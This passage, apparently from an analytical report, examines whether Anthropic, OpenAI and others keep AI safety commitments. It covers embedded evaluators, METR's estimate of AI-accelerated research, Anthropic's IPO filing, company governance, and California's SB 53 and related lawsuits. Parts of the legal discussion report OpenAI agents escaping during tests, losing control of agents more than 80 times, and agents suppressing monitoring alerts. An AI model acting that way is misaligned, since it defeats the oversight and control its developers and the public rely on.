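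Such evaluators could check a good deal about the delay. METR's staff had arrived by mid-October, before the training run was due to begin, so they may have been able to see plans Anthropic wrote when the run was still scheduled for November. They could check when pretraining starts, whether the chips were available, and which model Anthropic's researchers used on each day of a waiting period. With that evidence, METR could answer Tech Trenches' complaint that nobody outside Anthropic can audit the schedule.

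Evaluators would have more trouble with the exemption for safety work. An evaluator might see that engineers had used a new model on day six to rewrite part of the training system, and still have to decide whether the change improved safety or capability. If the change altered the model's architecture, the evaluator might not be allowed to see it. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. Access to company records also can't establish what Anthropic would have done if nobody had been watching.

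Six people can read only a fraction of what a large company produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and noted that big banks have teams of resident examiners. John Strand, owner of another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Krell's objection is strongest for broad questions, such as whether Anthropic's models are safe, but six people should be enough to find out when a training run started.

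Independence is a harder problem, because Anthropic chooses its evaluators. It requires that they own no stake in the company and don't depend on it financially. It also keeps METR's embedded team apart from other METR staff, who cannot see the team's work even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects trade secrets, but leaves the team's six members with fewer colleagues who can challenge their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, belongs to a tier of evaluators that need approval to publish.

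METR had already used deep access to Anthropic for a separate investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and was published on 5 November. It concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate, and found that AI still worked mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

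METR acknowledged weaknesses in the estimate. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees gave far higher estimates, reporting that they worked up to 12 times as fast with the newest internal model. METR treated these reports as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

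If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's delays are small compared with its acceleration. METR's central estimate on the benchmark index is that the company is progressing at 1.9 times its old speed, which amounts to 694 days of old-speed progress in a year. If all progress had stopped for six weeks, the total would still be 614 days, and progress did not stop completely. Amodei can fairly answer that he never promised to return to the speed of 2025, but someone who read only that Anthropic was slowing down would underestimate how fast it was moving.

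The investigation also shows how much a company can conceal while cooperating. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. "We redacted a lot," wrote Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), explaining that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a safety argument, but the redactions prevent outside experts from checking whether anything is likely to slow the acceleration.

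METR's conclusions could still cause Anthropic trouble. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that by her reading the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish promised a report from Anthropic on where it stood against that policy. But the publication could also help Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares, and news that its products were improving twice as fast could attract investors as easily as it alarmed people worried about safety.

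### Marketing, or rules for rivals?

The order of events around the training delay only partly supports Gary Marcus's charge that Anthropic's rhetoric was timed for its stock-market listing. In October, before the listing, Anthropic mentioned the delay among the risks that might put investors off. It publicised the delay as a safety measure on 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading. A company using the delay to sell its shares would more likely have publicised it as a safety measure before the listing. But a listed company still wants a good reputation and a high share price, so the timing doesn't rule out marketing.

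Other critics think Anthropic wants to slow down everybody else. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reported. He also objected that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but didn't address how to control the officials who would regulate it.

But a legal waiting period might not favour Anthropic. By the formula above, a 60-day wait delays a company by 30 days if its new models double the speed of its research, but by only 10 days if they speed it up by a fifth. The rule would therefore delay Anthropic more than its rivals if Anthropic gets more help from its models than they do. If they get more help, the rule would let Anthropic catch up, and Le Pogam's suspicion would be more plausible. Nobody has published comparable figures for Google or OpenAI.

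Amodei acknowledged the accusations of hype and regulatory capture in his September essay, and wrote that Anthropic had tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit. He largely agrees with people who distrust voluntary promises. As Mowshowitz quotes him, nobody should trust big technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution".

Mowshowitz takes a position between the company and its harshest critics. He called the promise of embedded evaluators excellent and supports much of the legislation Amodei wants. He also credits Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google for risk reports that often reveal embarrassing things about them, which a company interested only in its image would leave out. But he thinks that even the industry's best practice is far from adequate, and that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, encourages its rivals to do the same. He found no explanation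 in the November essay of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such a system safely, or of how the company would realise that it could not and then stop.

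## What investors, ownership and staff departures reveal

Whether Anthropic would ever stop is partly up to its shareholders, founders and employees, who profit when it carries on. In November 2026 the company began selling shares to the public, which required it to describe its business and risks in a registration statement. It filed the first public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. The *prospectus*, the part that investors read before buying, covers many of the same subjects as Amodei's essays.

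### Why a false prospectus is riskier than a false essay

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they checked the facts with reasonable care. Investors can also sue over a listed company's misleading blog post, but they generally have to prove the company knew the post was false or was reckless about it. Amodei published his November essay 11 days after trading began, so its promises carry some legal risk, but less than the same sentences would have carried in the prospectus.

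Courts judge a registration statement as it stood when it took effect, which Anthropic (2026) dates to 18 November. The company could correct it until then. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found that the 2 November version added a warning to investors that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. METR published its own estimate of the acceleration three days later. Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose how close it was to the threshold, even if it would have preferred to keep quiet.

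The same liability also distorts a prospectus. Investors sue companies for hiding dangers but rarely for exaggerating them, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, while those of SpaceX, which owns xAI, took up 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A warning that something "could" happen is therefore weak evidence. Statements about the company's present plans are better evidence, especially if they make the shares less attractive or contradict the company's public image.

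### What Anthropic told investors about restraint

Anthropic says on the cover page that it must "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" with the interests of the people it affects and with its public purpose. This duty allows its directors to give up profit for safety but sets no minimum amount they must give up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the company's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the stock.

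Anthropic also warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. But *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), a report on a September draft, quotes the company's belief that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. To the extent that Anthropic is right, its safety work is a good investment with little or no counterfactual cost. Investors could not check this because the draft contained no figure for spending on safety research. The closest figure is from a separate statement by Anthropic that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

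The prospectus was less ambitious about slowing down unilaterally than some of Amodei's readers may have hoped. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators by itself but wanted the rest of "pacing the frontier" to apply to the whole industry. A month later, Anthropic nevertheless adopted the 14-day wait alone. That counts in its favour, because it had told investors not to expect such a step.

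Anthropic's statements to investors about automated research are harder to reconcile with its public position. The company wants to "close the loop", meaning that its models would do the work of improving its models. According to Mowshowitz, it treats this as the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. Yet Amodei wants the law to slow the same process. The two positions are compatible if a law slows everyone, but a company that expects to lose without automated research is unlikely to hold back on its own for long.

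Anthropic admitted in the same document that such research could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News. It added that models might pass flaws on to their successors, and that these flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. He called this a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk.

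The filing also covers the government's retaliation over the Pentagon contract. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate the damage in court and to play it down when selling shares, though its lawyers would still have wanted a warning. The risk is more believable because Anthropic described it as serious in both settings, but a warning about possible harm doesn't help estimate how much revenue the company had lost.

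OpenAI's filing would make a useful comparison, but the company filed confidentially in June, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported, and does not plan to list before 2027. Sam Altman said OpenAI had delayed the listing to address safety concerns, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gave the more commercial reason that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. Both could be true, and waiting also lets OpenAI keep its contracts and risk factors private for longer.

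### Computing contracts worth hundreds of billions

Restraint is hardest for a company that must pay its bills whether or not it grows. Published totals for Anthropic's computing contracts range from $417 billion to $901 billion, mainly because they count different things. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* used the narrowest count, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) used the widest. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical commentary on the IPO filing, gives a total in between.

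| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Minimum future payments disclosed in October | Outlook Business |
| Roughly $500 billion | Deals that the commentary describes as non-cancellable, "depending on how one counts" | Los Angeles Times |
| At least $518 billion | Spending that Anthropic expected over a decade, reported in September | Observer |
| Roughly $800 billion | All computing commitments in the October filing, probably including deals that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned | Mowshowitz |
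| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September, as of 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases as of 10 November, many of them running to 2045 | Observer |

The $417 billion is the best measure of what Anthropic cannot avoid paying, and the $901 billion is the best measure of how large it plans to become. Neither is a good guide to the pressure it faces now, because only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. That is slightly more than the $67.8 billion Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate. But sales were still growing, and The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reported an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October.

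Anthropic also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*. In November it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion before fees, and arranged to sell another $26 billion privately to business partners. Together these sums would cover the next year's computing contracts more than three times over. Financial need alone would therefore not have forced Anthropic to start training in November, and the company could survive a delay much longer than six weeks.

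A halt of several years would be harder to afford. BusinessToday put the payments due by 2030 at more than $450 billion, and Anthropic's savings and share sale would cover only about half. The rest has to come from growth or from new investors, who would want to see growth. Many customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic also told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

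More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. Delaying a new model would put less revenue at risk than that, because customers switch to a new Claude model when one appears, and most would presumably have kept using the old one if it hadn't. The figure would be more worrying if customers had left for other companies whenever Anthropic's newest model was more than six months old.

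In signalling theory terms, these contracts tie Anthropic's hands in favour of growth. Amazon or Google can sue if Anthropic fails to pay, but nobody can sue merely because it drops the 14-day wait. One of the largest contracts is with SpaceXAI, a competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, expected in December 2026, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, six weeks cost about $4.3 billion, whether the chips train a new model, serve customers or sit idle.

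The chips freed by the training delay probably did not sit idle. Rijo reports that Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. A company paying extra for computing has plenty of other uses for its chips.

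### What a rising share price can show

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), on the German site Aktiencheck, put the gain in the company's market value at around $190 billion. If investors had thought the delay would be expensive, one might expect the price to have fallen.

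Economists use an *event study* to estimate how much of a price change is due to an announcement. They work out how the share would normally have moved that day, given what the market did, and subtract this from how it actually moved:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return).

Here *α* is the share's usual daily drift and *β* is how strongly it tends to respond to the market. A share with a *β* of 1.5 typically rises 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%. Researchers normally estimate both numbers from months of trading before the event. Anthropic had been listed for only six trading days, so any estimates for it are close to guesses.

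If *α* is zero, *β* is 1.5 and comparable AI shares rise 3% (all three figures are invented), the expected return is 4.5% and the abnormal return is 15.9 − 4.5, or 11.4%. Whether that is unusual depends on how much the price moves on ordinary days. If its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 8%, then 11.4% is only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance.

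A standard deviation that high is plausible for this share, which reached $115.10 on its first day and fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), citing CNBC, reported double-digit percentage gains on both 30 November and the previous trading day. The first of those gains came before the essay appeared.

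Other news could also explain much of the rise. Besides the purchases by index funds, *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* listed reports of an upcoming Anthropic announcement about encryption and speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations. AI shares in general were recovering. The investment site Motley Fool said the essay was not driving the price, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another Aktiencheck article.

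The essay contained several pieces of news that could have affected investors in different ways. Releasing a model later hurts sales, but Amodei also proposed legal waiting periods for every developer, which would stop rivals from using Anthropic's delay to overtake it. Investors may also have been relieved that such cautious plans made a scandal or a hostile regulator less likely. An event study measures only the combined effect of all this news.

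The market's reaction also measures only what surprised investors. The prospectus had already warned that safety measures might slow Anthropic down, and Tech Trenches reported that it also mentioned a delayed training run. If so, people who bought shares at $83 could have allowed for some of the cost. The postponement to January and the 14-day wait were news on 30 November, but the reaction to them would miss any cost already priced in.

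The most basic problem is that the delay probably cost too little to show up in Anthropic's valuation. The earlier illustrative estimate for six weeks was $390 million, or 0.03% of the roughly $1.23 trillion that Anthropic was worth before the announcement. Even the exaggerated figure of $7.8 billion is only 0.6%. Averaging many announcements would reduce the noise, but with a standard deviation of 8%, a researcher would need around 700 similar announcements to detect an effect of 0.6% reliably. So a researcher could not judge what the delay cost from the rise on 30 November, or from a fall of the same size.

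Share prices might still help measure a much larger sacrifice, but they reflect what investors expect to happen, and investors may not believe the company. Suppose a two-year pause would cost Anthropic $300 billion and investors see a 10% chance that the company will go through with it. Announcing the pause should then lower Anthropic's value by only $30 billion. The price would barely move if investors were sure that Anthropic would abandon the pause, or that Congress would soon impose one on everyone. A mild reaction can therefore mean that investors think a limit will cost little, that they expect rivals to adopt it too, or that they doubt the company will keep it.

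Rivals' share prices could help tell these apart. If investors expected Google to win Anthropic's customers, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, should have risen relative to the market. But Alphabet owns more than 5% of Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it also gains when Anthropic does well. Meta's shares would be a slightly cleaner test, though Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

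### Who can keep or drop a limit

Anthropic divided control between its founders, its employees and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members, who have no financial stake in the company, elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Employees get a separate class of shares that carries votes on only a few matters.

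In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) relayed a warning from Harvard Law about the listing. The structure Anthropic published in October largely answers that warning on voting, because outside investors can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. They still have less direct power, because Anthropic needs money for its computing contracts and investors who dislike its limits can decline to supply more.

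The founders' power is also long-lasting. According to the Los Angeles Times commentary, it ends about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. The commentary says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders no longer cared about safety and tried to use their majority on the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If that is right, the staff might settle a dispute over a red line. Many of them joined because of the company's safety record, and nearly all of them would be richer if the shares rose.

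The founders also have a financial interest. Each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the offering and keep a stake worth more than $18 billion, according to BusinessToday. A limit that lowered the share price by 10% would cost each of them about $1.8 billion. Amodei wrote in January that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive. But they may care a great deal about the causes they want to support, so the pledge does not remove their interest in a high share price.

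When OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. On paper, this power is more direct than the Trust's, because the committee can act on a product without first replacing anyone. However, most of the foundation's directors at the time also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing their own decisions.

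Mark Zuckerberg owns a minority of Meta's shares but controls about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. He can keep an expensive limit even if other shareholders object, or drop it whenever he changes his mind. Outsiders trying to predict how long a limit at Meta will last therefore mostly have to predict what Zuckerberg will do.

Neither Anthropic's Trust nor OpenAI's safety committee is publicly known to have overruled managers to stop something profitable. Anthropic's policy requires the board to consult the Trust about changes, and the Trust did not prevent the company from giving up its promise to pause unilaterally, though it may have agreed with the change. A veto can also work without being used, if managers don't propose what they expect the trustees to reject. Minutes showing that managers withdrew a plan because of the Trust would be good evidence of this,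 but outsiders are unlikely to see them.

Managers and founders, on the other hand, have refused or delayed profitable deals and products. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Zuckerberg says he delayed a Muse model. OpenAI announced its decision as the company's own. If the foundation's committee had forced it on reluctant managers, it would be the first real test of that committee's power. For now, these limits seem to depend more on the people who run the companies than on the bodies meant to restrain them.

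The most dramatic attempt by such a body to restrain a company failed. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many with job offers from Microsoft. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not run the company without its staff, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

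When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, it was not trying to enforce a particular red line, and it explained itself so poorly that employees had reasons besides money to side with him. But they were also about to get a chance to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and they would have lost that money if the company had collapsed. This is a bad precedent for any arrangement, including Anthropic's, in which employees decide between a founder and a safety body.

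### What employees know, and why they leave

Employees know things that a prospectus leaves out, such as whether safety researchers got the computing power they asked for or whether managers shortened a test to meet a launch date. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have substantial private information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it. They asked companies to set up anonymous ways to report concerns and to stop punishing people for criticism.

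Signing an open letter carries little risk when thousands sign it, and more when only a few do and they use their names. Six of the 2024 letter's thirteen signatories stayed anonymous, which protected their careers but made their claims harder to check. The letter asked for better reporting channels, which is different from accusing a company of breaking a promise. It is good evidence that some insiders were afraid to speak, but much weaker evidence about any particular red line.

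Resigning costs more, particularly for someone who gives up shares. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned. His refusal was still a costly signal, because he believed at the time that he would lose the money. OpenAI had given other departing employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought of the company.

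Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before he had worked there long enough to keep his equity. The company was about to list its shares, so leaving then was probably expensive, and it is hard to dismiss his warning as something he said for money.

But Coxon's sincerity does not show that Anthropic broke a limit. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%, Wang and Soni reported. Amodei has put the chance of such a catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. People at Anthropic can evidently agree that the danger is enormous and still disagree about whether working there reduces it. Coxon's resignation is therefore better evidence of how an insider sees the danger than of whether the company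 keeps its commitments.

Companies can reply that people who leave are not a representative sample, since satisfied employees rarely resign or publicise their satisfaction. In a large company, some employees will almost certainly leave and criticise it even if it keeps every promise. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical employees, each with a 0.5% chance per year of leaving and publicly criticising its safety record, whatever its conduct. It would average five such departures a year, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. A single resignation would then hardly change an outsider's view, but 30 in a year would be alarming.

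The people who stay are not representative either. Those who lost faith in the company may already have left, and those who remain own shares that would fall in value if they revealed a scandal. A survey in which 95% of employees said they trusted the company's safety promises would be biased for the same reasons.

A departing employee's allegations usually reveal more than the number of people who leave. Journalists could check Jan Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI with his colleagues, and their reporting supported him. Nobody can check a general statement that a company has lost its way. At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the company's unredacted risk reports, so if one of them made a specific accusation that the public version was misleading, it would deserve much more weight than an outsider's suspicion.

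Resignations at Anthropic will become harder to interpret once employees can sell their shares. The first restrictions on sales by existing shareholders end on 15 December 2026, and most holders will be free to sell by about the middle of 2027 at the latest, according to *Anthropic-Aktie*. Employees will then have less to lose by speaking out, so some may reveal things they have kept to themselves. Many others will leave because they can afford to, so a wave of departures in 2027 could look like a protest even if most of those leaving are retiring early.

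## What changes when a limit is written into law

Shareholders, founders and employees can change their minds about a red line without being fined. Legislators can make a company's promise legally binding, as they have in California, where the company still writes most of the promise itself.

### How a company's own text becomes enforceable

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that California's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

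Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (roughly, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage). According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a company can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework, failing to publish a required document, or making a prohibited false statement. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

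SB 53 makes it riskier for a developer to ignore a promise but not much harder to withdraw one. Suppose a developer's framework says that it will finish red-teaming before every release. Before 2026, skipping the tests would have led to some bad press. Now the attorney general can sue. But the developer can also delete the promise, publish the new version with its reasons for the change within 30 days, and release its next model without the tests.

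California's *SB 53* also requires large developers to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Officials could check a company's public claims against them, but outsiders would not know whether anyone had.

Consumer-protection law covers almost anything a company tells the public. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, not that anyone relied on it. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI under this law over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran under strict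 control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If a court agrees, OpenAI can't undo the deception by rewriting a policy afterwards.

### Why a liable company may promise less

Both laws penalise a gap between what a company says and what it does, and the company can close the gap by promising less. For example, a developer might promise to publish test results within 10 days of each release, make 12 releases a year and expect to be late twice. Under SB 53 it could face up to $2 million a year in penalties and an investigation. It could remove that risk at no cost by changing the promise to "normally within 30 days".

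A fine of that size does little to enforce expensive promises. If releasing a dangerous model early would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, the company will not hold it back to avoid paying $1 million. Small fines may therefore lead lawyers to cut the modest, checkable promises from a framework without making the company more likely to keep the costly ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated the text the law covers from their descriptions of their ambitions. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and told Fortune that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The separation may be innocent, since regulators ask for particular headings and definitions. Still, readers can compare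 each pair of documents, and the company may have been unwilling to be sued over anything that appears only in the voluntary one.

A company's candour can also be used against it in court. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pointed out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That helps him argue that OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. He also used OpenAI's published findings that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company that had never looked for these problems would have published less that could be used against it. Legislators can reduce the incentive to keep quiet by making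 such disclosures compulsory, as SB 53 does for serious incidents.

### Fines measured against revenue

The table uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which comes to $67.8 billion over a year, as an example of a large developer's income.

| Law | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
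| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Do not deceive the public or do business unlawfully | $2,500 per violation, plus repayment and court orders | Depends on how a court counts violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document models; assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

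The version of New York's law that legislators passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the current one. It banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, so coverage of the original vote describes a capability limit that New York doesn't have.

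Illinois has its own law, SB 315, and California added laws on audits in 2026. Audits could matter more than somewhat higher fines, because they make a breach harder to hide.

Only the European fine comes close to outweighing the profit from a serious breach. In the earlier illustration, releasing a model six weeks sooner was worth $390 million. A $1 million fine would not deter a company from doing that, even if the fine were certain. A fine of 3% of $67.8 billion is about $2 billion, which would deter the company if it saw more than a 19% chance of paying the full amount (390 ÷ 2,034). The real deterrent is probably weaker, because the European Commission can fine less than the maximum and uses turnover from the previous financial year, which for a company growing this fast may be a fraction of the current figure. The €15 million alternative affects only companies with a turnover below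 €500 million.

The Unfair Competition Law is the hardest to assess. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties, at $2,500 per violation, would total $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person deceived, and a million people would bring the penalties to $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

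Consumer-protection cases elsewhere have produced very large sums. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims about teenagers and social media, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. That is about three times 3% of Meta's 2025 revenue. But the case was about harm that had already happened to many people, whereas a capability limit is meant to prevent a disaster that may never occur.

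### What enforcers have done so far

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level against a model acting against its developer's wishes, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no firm evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this and was confident it had complied.

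No public penalty or court ruling has followed. The dispute shows why vague wording is useful to a company that can be held liable for breaking its own rules. If the company can decide what a rule means after an alleged breach, an enforcer has to prove that the company's reading is unreasonable.

The Midas Project's next allegations, in September, concerned a more plainly worded commitment. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. Forlini reported that OpenAI had not published tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. One of the four categories was loss of control, which the company's Preparedness Framework does not cover. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to its system cards. If each missing tier counted as a violation, the maximum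 penalty would be $12 million (3 models × 4 categories), or an hour and a half of revenue for a company of Anthropic's size. Assigning the tiers would have cost OpenAI very little, unless a high tier required it to do something expensive.

California then moved fairly quickly, though mainly under older laws. Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. When Bonta sued on 16 November, he alleged unfair competition and public nuisance but brought no claims directly under SB 53. The older laws offer broader remedies, including an order to change how OpenAI tests its models.

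OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed incidents. But the complaint also concerns what OpenAI told people, and a company can't defend a false assurance by showing that other companies face the same risk. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

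Eight other states sued OpenAI in October under their own consumer-protection laws, mostly over harm to children and vulnerable users. They also accuse the company of misleading the public about safety testing. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reported that Arkansas wants to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place. Such a court order would limit the pace of OpenAI's development on terms the company did not write and could not withdraw. No American AI statute yet sets a limit of this kind.

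A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, but usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It typically obtains an order first, and each breach of the order can then cost the company more than $50,000. The inquiry has produced no public finding, so it offers little evidence of whether any company broke a promise.

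### The White House accord

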